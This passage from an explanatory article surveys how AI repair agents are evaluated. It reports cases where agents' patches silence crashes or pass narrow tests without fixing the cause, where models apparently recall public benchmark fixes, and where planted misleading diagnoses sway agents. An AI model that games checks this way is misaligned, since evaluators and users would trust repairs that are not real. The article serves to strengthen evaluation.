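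These results show that the chain helps, but not why. To find out, Smytzek and colleagues gave two of the agents altered chains, using Qwen3.5. In the next table, the percentages show how much of the full chain's gain each version kept:

share of gain = (resolved with this version − resolved with no chain) / (resolved with the full chain − resolved with no chain).

| What the agent received | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
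|---|---|---|
| No chain (average of three runs) | 118.0 issues | 51.7 issues |
| Full chain (average of three runs) | 198.3 (100%) | 173.0 (100%) |
| Chain from another issue in the same project | 119 (1%) | 54 (2%) |
| The same links in random order | 150 (40%) | 96 (37%) |
| Only the locations that the links name | 125 (9%) | 66 (12%) |
| Full chain in more neutral wording | 197 (98%) | 169 (97%) |
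| Output of the failing tests, no chain | 150 (40%) | Not tested |
| Full chain and output of the failing tests | 234 (144%) | Not tested |

The unrelated chains were about as long as the real ones and looked just as plausible, so the gain came from information about the specific failure, not from extra text or a prompt to think about causes. Locations alone barely helped, so benchmarks that grade only the component an agent names may not measure whether it understands the failure well enough to fix it.

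The shuffled chains also lacked the words "leads to" between links. But the neutral version replaced those words with "then" and kept almost all of the gain, so the loss came from the changed order.

### What the chain does not settle

FORECAST derives its chains from the developers' tests, which also decide whether a patch passes. Three of the five agents never see these tests, so they might have gained simply from learning something about them. But that can't explain all the gains, because RepairAgent runs the same tests as part of its normal work and gained more than any other agent. mini-SWE-agent also gained only 40% as much when it received the failing tests' output instead of the chain. Outside a benchmark, though, someone would first have to write a test that reproduces the bug.

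A cause chain is also not quite a diagnosis, because FORECAST checks that each link separates failing from passing runs, but not that one link causes the next. Proving causation would require changing the program's state mid-run and seeing whether the failure disappears.

The chain raised success rates even when it didn't name a file that the developers changed in their own fix. On the 134 of 300 issues where it named no such file, success rates rose by 20.7 points (Haiku 4.5) and 22.8 points (Qwen3.5), compared with 23.7 and 26.6 points on the other 166. Smytzek and colleagues think the chain helps by showing which code the failing test runs and where its behavior departs from normal, which narrows the search. The experiment shows that accurate, specific information about a failure produces more repairs. It doesn't show that the agents needed a correct statement of the fault, or how often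 their own diagnoses produced their repairs.

One of the researchers also checked 100 passing patches by hand, 50 from each of two agent-model pairs, against the developers' fixes. Of these, 43 and 45 did what the developers intended. The other 7 and 5 passed the tests but missed part of the intent, which can happen with any test-based check. Of the patches for issues that the agent had resolved only with the chain in the main experiment, 19 of 20 and 21 of 24 were correct, so the additional repairs were about as sound as the rest. The reviewer knew which patches came from runs with the chain, which could have biased the verdicts.

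### When the agent has the right diagnosis and the wrong repair

If a correct diagnosis has little effect in such an experiment, the agent may not know which repair follows from it. R2Act, a benchmark of 302 incidents by Qi and colleagues, measures this step from diagnosis to repair. Five language models that retrieved reference material before answering chose invalid actions in 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents. Without retrieval, the range was 59.1% to 75.3%.

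The worst results came from faults in DNS, the system that turns a service's name into a network address. In one incident, the shopping-cart service could no longer look up a service it depends on. The valid action is to repair the lookup. Restarting the cart service doesn't help, because the rule that breaks the lookup is outside that service and remains after the restart. The five models named the right service in 88% to 100% of DNS incidents, but none produced a valid repair plan.

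That zero may overstate the problem. Qi and colleagues replayed the plans of one model, Qwen, and report that its DNS plans often didn't specify which dependency to repair, so some may have contained the right action in incomplete form. Excluding DNS faults, which account for 96 of the 302 incidents, raises Qwen's share of valid plans from 48% to 71%.

R2Act gives the true service and fault type to a fixed table that assigns one repair to each type, but it doesn't compare the same model with and without a supplied diagnosis. The table's plans were valid in 59.9% of incidents, close to the 60.5% that the best of the five models reached after a correct diagnosis. The table is crude, since it prescribes a restart even for DNS faults. A general label such as "DNS fault in the cart service" also leaves out details that the repair needs.

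The replay can't reveal accidental successes. Qi and colleagues ran all 302 of Qwen's plans on a live system, but counted a recovery only if they had already judged the plan valid. All 146 valid plans restored the service. We don't know how many of the other 156 also did, perhaps through a restart that happened to work.

An agent may also understand a diagnosis at first but later stop following it. *AgentTether* (2026), which studied reruns of failed customer-service tasks from τ-bench, concludes that supplying a diagnosis once is not enough and that the guidance must stay in force throughout the rerun. An evaluator should therefore check whether the agent's later commands still fit the diagnosis. Another useful arm of the experiment would supply the correct repair along with the diagnosis. If success rises only in that arm, the agent's weakness is in choosing repairs.

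### Human and machine diagnoses

An experiment can also compare diagnoses from different sources. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine diagnoses for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Here the fault is the agent's own mistake. In one task, the agent had to draw a line chart. It treated "Points and Lines" as selected when "Points Only" was highlighted, and produced a chart without lines.

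The researchers took 144 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and let the same model try again with different help. In one test, it restarted just before the mistake. In the other, it continued from where the failed attempt ended, after 50 steps. The table shows how many tasks it then completed.

| Diagnosis supplied | Restarted before the mistake | Continued after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 12.5% |
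| None, but the agent is asked to diagnose itself | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| Machine | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Machine, with access to records of earlier failures | 29.9% | 25.7% |
| Human | 31.9% | 29.2% |

Asking the agent to diagnose itself rescued only two more tasks in each test. Human diagnoses rescued 26 and 24 more than no diagnosis.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagnoses matched the human ones on both the exact type of mistake and the step where it happened in only 19.4% of cases. Even so, without the earlier records, they produced 81% of the human diagnoses' gain in the first test and 54% in the second.

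One possible reason is that every supplied record also said what the agent should have done instead, which could help even if the label or step was wrong. Only the guided agents had a program that, after each action, described the screen, located text on it and suggested where to click. These aids might account for part of the gain, including the gain seen with human diagnoses. In the restart test, the machine arm also began from the step the machine had identified, while the others began from the step people had identified, so Zhang and colleagues describe that test as a comparison of whole packages. Testing an unrelated diagnosis with the same screen aids and starting point would show how much the diagnosis itself contributed.

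### How much changes when nothing changes

Zhang and colleagues reran only failed attempts, and about one in eight succeeded without any diagnosis. In any experiment that starts from failures, some reruns can succeed by chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of repairing each of 90 problems, so it fails about 45 in the first round. If an evaluator reruns those 45 with a useless diagnosis, 22 or 23 will probably succeed, and an evaluator who compares them only with the first round would credit the diagnosis with all of them. Rerunning the same 45 without the diagnosis would succeed about as often, which would show that the diagnosis didn't help.

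Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) used this control in *AskALCF* to test a chatbot that helps users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. Their system diagnoses why an answer was poor, for example because the documentation lacked the information or because the chatbot's instructions were bad. They changed the part the system identified as the cause, and measured results before the change, after it, and in a repeat run with nothing changed. About a quarter of individual answers differed in the unchanged repeat.

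One diagnosis was that the chatbot's instructions made it ask users too many clarifying questions. The researchers rewrote the instructions and replayed 288 user questions with two models.

| Model | Asked for clarification before | Unchanged repeat | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| GPT-5.6 | 69 | 68 | 37 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, a before-and-after comparison shows a drop of 44, but 17 of that occurred when the instructions were repeated unchanged, so 27 is a better estimate of the effect. The new instructions also made both models fail more often to ask for information they needed. Compared with the unchanged repeat, these failures rose from 4 to 9 cases for one model and from 17 to 24 for the other.

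Jiang and colleagues also used an unrelated page as a control when they suspected a gap in the documentation. When they gave the model a new page about the missing topic directly, the share of expected facts used in its answers rose from 7.0% to 20.2%. With an unrelated page of the same size, the share was 6.0%. This supports the diagnosis that the information was missing, although in normal use the chatbot would still have to find the page itself. These experiments tested answers to questions rather than repairs to live services, but the controls would work the same way for repairs.

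Totals can hide much of the random variation. In one of their runs, 27 of 188 answers changed, but the overall rate moved by only 1.6 points because changes in opposite directions canceled out. Smytzek and colleagues found the same when they repeated their experiment. Between runs of the same agent under the same conditions, totals differed by at most 7 issues, but with Qwen3.5 the outcome differed on as many as 73 of the 300 issues. An evaluator who wants to know whether a diagnosis led the agent to solve a particular problem therefore needs many runs of that problem in each arm.

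### A wrong diagnosis that sounds right

Smytzek and colleagues found no detectable harm from an unrelated chain, but they didn't test a related, misleading one, which would be closer to what happens in run 2. When checkout is failing, a report that checkout is short of memory is harder to dismiss than a report of a full disk in the product catalog, because checkout does run close to its memory limit.

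*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes a test of this kind for code repair. A language model uses the bug report and the correct patch to write a plausible but wrong explanation of the bug. The evaluators insert this explanation into an agent's run and classify what the agent does next. Some agents accept the explanation without checking it against the code, and one then made a redundant and incorrect change to the function named in the explanation. Others are partly influenced and may, for instance, investigate the wrong function first. The ideal agent rejects the explanation and plans from correct information.

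*FaulT-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to computer networks. Agents receive a user's trouble ticket that is either accurate or wrong in a specific way, such as naming the wrong device or the wrong cause. The benchmark tests whether they correct the error or accept it.

Giving the agent a misleading diagnosis can also test whether its repair depends on what it believes. In the shop, an agent might raise the memory limit when told that checkout is short of memory, but restore PAYMENT_ADDR when told about that variable. Its repairs would then depend on the diagnosis, whereas an agent that rolls back both times is ignoring it. If the agent restores the variable both times, it probably checked the configuration itself, and the command log can be used to confirm this.

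### Two faults with the same symptom

A stricter version of this test uses two faults that look alike at first but need different repairs. For the shop, the first fault could be the missing PAYMENT_ADDR, and the second a network rule that blocks checkout from reaching payment. Both produce the error "cannot reach the payment service". The first repair is to restore the variable and the second is to remove the rule, and neither fixes the other fault. The evaluator introduces both faults well before the latest change, so a rollback to the previous version fixes neither.

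The agent faces each fault in a separate run and gets credit only if it repairs both. An agent that always restores the variable passes half of its runs but none of the pairs. One that picks one of the two repairs at random passes a quarter of the pairs on average. To do better, an agent has to check something that distinguishes the faults, such as checkout's configuration or the network rules.

An agent would also pass every pair without a diagnosis if it tried one repair and then the other, so the evaluator should score the first change separately from the final result. Allowing only one change would be simpler, but it would fail an agent like the one in run 5, which learned from an unsuccessful repair.

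The evaluator also has to make sure that no single action works for both faults. Switching checkout to a backup payment provider, for example, might get orders through in either case. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports similar successes in simulated organisms with a faulty gene or signal, where changing a gene further along the chain of effects can compensate for the fault without repairing it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus identified the fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%.

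Paired faults work well in experiments that give the agent a diagnosis, because the correct diagnosis of each fault is a plausible wrong diagnosis of the other. The next table shows what three idealized agents would achieve if they could make only one change per run.

| Agent | No diagnosis | Correct diagnosis | The other fault's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes what it is told, and otherwise guesses | 50% | 100% | 0% |
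| Always makes the same repair | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Checks the system before acting | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real agents will fall somewhere between these, but the pattern separates habit from both trust and investigation, which a single success rate can't do.

As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to pair faults in this way and grade the repairs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) comes close, pairing records of failures that have the same symptom but different origins, but it grades only diagnoses. In some tests, it hides enough of each record that the two look identical. The correct answer is then that the evidence is insufficient, and an agent that names an origin gets no credit even if it happens to be right.

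The hard faults in Cloud-OpsBench also require agents to tell apart causes with similar symptoms, such as slow responses. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 87% of the easy faults in OnlineBoutique but only 45% of the hard ones. Because the benchmark's incidents are recordings, an evaluator would have to recreate these faults on a live system to see which repairs the agents choose.

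## Apply the checks to code repair

An agent that repairs code leaves behind a patch, a set of changed lines that anyone can read, run again and compare with the developers' fix. Evaluators of running services, by contrast, have to watch traffic and look for relapses after a restart. The outcome check for a patch is usually a *test suite* or a *crash reproducer*. A test suite calls the repaired code and compares the results with the expected ones. A crash reproducer runs the program on the input that used to crash it, and the patch passes if the program no longer crashes.

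A crash reproducer is the weaker check, because it doesn't specify what the program should do instead of crashing. It can also pass because the patched program doesn't compile or the reproducer times out, since no crash appears in either case. *P2Patch* (2026), a paper on repairing security flaws, gives each check three possible outcomes (reproduced, blocked or inconclusive) so that a broken test system doesn't count as a repair.

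### A patch that only silences the error

Suppose the shop calculates discounts with this code:

```python
DISCOUNTS = {"SPRING10": 10}

def percent_off(code):
    return DISCOUNTS.get(code)

def total(price, code):
    return price - price * percent_off(code) / 100
```

A customer types "spring10" in small letters. The function `percent_off` finds no such code and returns `None`, and `total` crashes because it can't multiply by `None`. An agent submits this patch:

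```python
def total(price, code):
    if percent_off(code) is None:
        return price
    return price - price * percent_off(code) / 100
```

The patch stops the crash, so it passes a test that reproduces the crash, but the customer pays $50 for a $50 order instead of $45. The fault is in the lookup, which should read `DISCOUNTS.get(code.upper())`. A test that checks for a $45 total would fail with the agent's patch and pass with the corrected lookup.

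However, the agent's patch handles a case that the corrected lookup doesn't. If a customer types "WINTER99", a code that never existed, the corrected lookup still crashes. The developers may well want both changes. Whether a patch treats a symptom therefore depends on what the program is supposed to do, which may not be in the bug report.

Undoing the latest change, like the rollback in run 2, can also pass a narrow test. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in jsoup, a library that reads web pages and XML files. A one-line change made the parser convert closing tags to lower case, so `</FOO>` no longer matched `<FOO>`. Reverting the line would fix this under the default XML settings and pass a test that used only those settings, but tags could still fail to match if a user had configured the parser to convert names to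 lower case. The developers instead made both opening and closing tags follow the configuration.

### Linux kernel crashes

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Live-kBench, a benchmark of bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The bugs come from crashes that Syzbot, an automated testing service, finds in new kernel versions. The benchmark collects new crashes every week. Its first release has 534 bugs, reported between April 2024 and December 2025.

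The agent receives the crash report, a program that triggers the crash (the reproducer) and the kernel's source code. It can also use a tool that compiles its patched kernel and tries to trigger the crash again. After the agent finishes, the evaluators run the reproducer 25 times, because many kernel crashes happen only some of the time. Of 5,340 patches from one agent, 285 prevented the crash in the first five runs but not in a later one.

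A judge model then compares each patch with the developers' fix. It votes nine times, and the majority decides whether the two match. To match, they must have the same structure and logic, though variable names can differ. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

| Model | Crash stopped | Crash stopped, same as developers' fix | Crash stopped, different fix |
|---|---|---|---|
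| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2% | 19.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2% | 14.7% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6% | 8.2% | 40.4% |

These models date from late 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The gap between the columns is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 396 crashes, and in 290 of those cases (73%) its patch differed from the developers'.

Some of the 290 are surely good patches written differently. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the two rates as limits, with the true share of valid patches somewhere between 20% and 74%. They describe three common ways in which a patch stops the crash without a proper repair, but don't report how often each occurs:

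- An *early return* leaves the function before it reaches the check that fails. The discount patch above works this way.
- A *silent error* sets a variable to a harmless value when the code should have reported an error.
- An *incoherent hotfix* prevents the crash but leaves related data or error handling in an inconsistent state.

The crash tool seems to encourage such patches. With Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the share of crashes stopped from 58.1% to 75.0%, but the share of patches equivalent to the developers' rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the increase in stopped crashes to suppressed crashes. They can't say how much, because their strict standard also excludes valid patches that take another approach. When they instead told the agent which files the developers had changed, it stopped fewer crashes (69.4%) but matched the developers' fix slightly more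 often (17.2%).

A crash reproducer can also fail a correct patch. Some patches fixed the reported crash, but the same input then reached a separate, older bug and crashed the program again. The benchmark counts these patches as failures.

### Security patches under more inputs

An obvious improvement is to test a patch on more inputs than the one in the crash report. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 213 security flaws in C and C++ programs. It uses *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many automatically altered inputs, to find other inputs that trigger the same flaw. It also includes harmless inputs, on which the patched program must produce the same output as it would with a hand-checked reference patch. The patch must also pass the project's own tests.

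| Agent | Original crash stopped | All related crashes stopped | Normal behavior correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.8) | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

The two OpenHands agents scored almost the same on the original crash alone, at 98.1% and 96.2%. On the full set of checks, the agent with the newer model scored 16 points higher. However, Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose fix lies outside the *crash stack*, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. The gap would probably be smaller for flaws that an agent can repair where the program crashes.

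They chose these flaws because agents tend to patch the code shown in the crash report. In an older benchmark, the developers' fixes for 92 flaws were outside the crash stack. In 64% of those cases, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the stack and still passed the crash test.

One of the older flaws is in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler passes up to 14 arguments to a function one by one, but has to pack 15 or more into a list. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes failed to pack 15 arguments, and mruby then crashed when it ran the compiled program and tried to read a list that wasn't there. The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the argument is a list. With this patch, a similar operation elsewhere still crashes. Worse, if the first of the 15 arguments happens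 to be a list itself, the agent's check passes and mruby silently uses that list's contents as the arguments.

Even many extra crash inputs don't catch every such patch. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared Codex with their own agent, Kumushi, on 178 flaws, using GPT-5.2 for both. Codex produced 153 patches that stopped the crash, passed the project's tests and survived 12 hours of fuzzing, and Kumushi produced 152. Reviewers who didn't know which agent had written a patch then judged whether it removed the cause. They classed 34 of the Codex patches (22%) and 23 of the Kumushi patches (15%) as symptom fixes. The most common kind was a guard at the point of the crash, which accounted for 20 of the 57.

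### Patches that pass SWE-bench

Test suites miss faulty patches too. The best-known examples come from SWE-bench, the benchmark family behind the FORECAST experiments. For each bug report, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug, so a patch can pass even if it breaks other tests in the project.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that people had checked for quality. The patches came from three of the best tools at the time. When the researchers ran every test the developers had written, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. One had changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an old format, so the existing code could no longer decode it.

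They then looked for faults that the developers' tests also miss. Their program, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests intended to pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test only if it always passes with one and fails at least once with the other. PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

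A difference alone doesn't make a patch wrong, so Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the bug reports didn't specify the behavior in question. They estimate from this that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that the tools' success rates were 6.4 points too high (the abstract gives 6.2). If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

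One of the 22 closely resembles the discount patch. SymPy, a mathematics library, rejected ordinary points in the plane with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. This happened only when the user had switched off automatic evaluation, because the check for imaginary numbers then flagged every number as imaginary. The developers corrected the check. The tool's patch instead skipped it whenever automatic evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

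### The right file and the wrong place

Sometimes the tests do catch a symptom patch. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks and found 12 tasks that looked easy but no agent had solved. For each, the developers had changed at most ten lines in one file, and human annotators had estimated that the work would take less than an hour.

The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failure in 10 of the 12 tasks to poor judgment about where to change the code or how broadly to change it. For example, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens. When a user saved a figure, the library stored the doubled value, then doubled it again when the user loaded the figure, so 200 became 400 and then 800. The developers fixed this with three lines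 that restore the original value before saving. The agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display.

As in the FORECAST experiments, knowing the location was far from enough. But some of these tasks may also have been unfair. In one, the agent made the change the bug report suggested, whereas the developers had redesigned the code.

### When tests reject a correct patch

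OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't mention. For one SymPy task, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, but the description covered only one.

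These figures describe tasks that a strong model found difficult, so they apply to the sort of task that no agent solves but not to the whole benchmark. If the 12 tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined were typical of the audited group, about seven would have a flawed test or description.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The problems this time included tests that cover too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and AI agents under human supervision did so in 4.1%.

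### Compare the remedies

| Remedy | What it caught | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Run all of the developers' tests | 68 of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench | Missed 11 of the 22 patches that reviewers found incorrect. Flawed tests reject correct patches. |
| Try more crash inputs | With Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol), the pass rate fell from 97.2% to 81.7% | After 12 hours of fuzzing, 57 of 305 passing patches were still symptom fixes. |
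| Compare the behavior of two patches | Differences in 260 of 877 patches | Of 77 differing patches examined, 4 were correct and 51 undecidable. |
| Have people review the patch | The 57 symptom fixes | Reviewers disagreed on 14% to 19% of paired judgments. |
| Have a judge model compare it with the developers' fix | 290 crash-stopping kernel patches that differ from the fix | On 79 patches, 3 false matches and 5 missed ones. It can't tell a valid alternative from a bad patch. |

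Every check except the extra crash inputs relies partly on the developers' work, which can be wrong. Shen and colleagues found that some changes labeled as security fixes did not remove the cause, and dropped those tasks. Wang, Basque and colleagues gave their reviewers the developers' patch only as a reference. The reviewers first reproduced each crash and worked out its cause themselves.

Wang, Basque and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 minutes to review a patch, so three reviews of each of their 305 patches would take about 244 hours. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.57 for the Codex patches and 0.62 for Kumushi's. *DynaFix* (2025) describes a faster procedure that is common in program repair. Two people compare each passing patch with the developers' patch, accept a different patch if it repairs the same defect in an equivalent way, and discuss any disagreement.

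Judge models are faster, and their mistakes may partly cancel out. In the kernel study's test against human verdicts, the judge recognized 20 of 25 equivalent patches and 51 of 54 different ones. Suppose it made errors at the same rates on the 396 crash-stopping patches from Claude Opus 4.5, of which it accepted 106. The correction for judge errors used earlier for SREGym then gives

(106 − 0.056 · 396) / (0.80 + 0.944 − 1) ≈ 113

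equivalent patches, only seven more than the judge reported. The strict definition of equivalence is a much larger source of uncertainty than the judge's mistakes.

A judge that can run code is more useful than one that only reads it. In an example from *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a patch passed the test for the reported bug but made five previously passing tests fail. The judge ran the complete suite, found the failures, and used the developers' patch to explain them. The agent had applied its change to all types of data when it should have applied it to only one.

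The remedies work best together. An evaluator can first run all the tests and extra crash inputs, then use a program like PatchDiff to find the remaining patches that behave differently from the developers' patches. Reviewers then receive an input for which the two patches give different results, and only have to decide which result is right. If the bug report doesn't settle that, they should record the patch as undecided instead of counting it as wrong. They should also review a sample of the patches that showed no difference, because a patch may share a fault with the developers' version.

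### A correct patch is weak evidence of a diagnosis

An agent whose patch passes all these checks may still not have worked out what was wrong, because it may have seen the answer before. SWE-bench's bugs and fixes are public, and language models train on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, given a short hint about a Django task, could name the file, the function and the exact condition that the developers had added. In another task, the tests required a parameter that the description never explicitly asked for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

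A patch that closely matches the developers' fix may have been memorized. Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches on an older security benchmark were extremely similar to the developers' fixes. They treat these as probably memorized, although some bugs have one short, obvious fix. In PatchBench, they move each flaw into a newer version of the program and rewrite the code around it, so that a remembered patch no longer fits. On the kernel benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro matched the developers' fix in 16.7% of attempts for bugs fixed before its training data ended and 13.6% for later ones. This difference also suggests memorization, but with 534 bugs it could be due to chance.

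Trial and error can also lead to a correct patch. Sahoo and colleagues rated 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as lucky, for instance because the agent retried blindly or never verified its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. They scored how the agent worked, so a run with a low score could still include a correct diagnosis.

A symptom patch doesn't prove that the agent misdiagnosed the bug, either. In one case that Wang, Basque and colleagues describe, a damaged audio file specifies an impossible block size, and the decoder writes past the end of its memory. In its reasoning, Codex stated the correct fix, which was to reject any file whose block size doesn't fit the number of channels. After reading more of the surrounding code, it instead added limits inside the decoding loop, where the crash occurs. An evaluator would need to read both the reasoning and the patch to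 see that Codex had identified the cause but hadn't fixed it.

Evaluators of code repair therefore need a separate diagnosis as much as evaluators of running services do. They could also ask the agent to predict, before it edits anything, which other inputs will fail. In the discount example, an agent that has found the fault should predict that "Spring10" crashes and "SPRING10" works. An agent that has only seen `None` in the error message has no basis for that prediction. The evaluator can check the agent's answer by running the original code.
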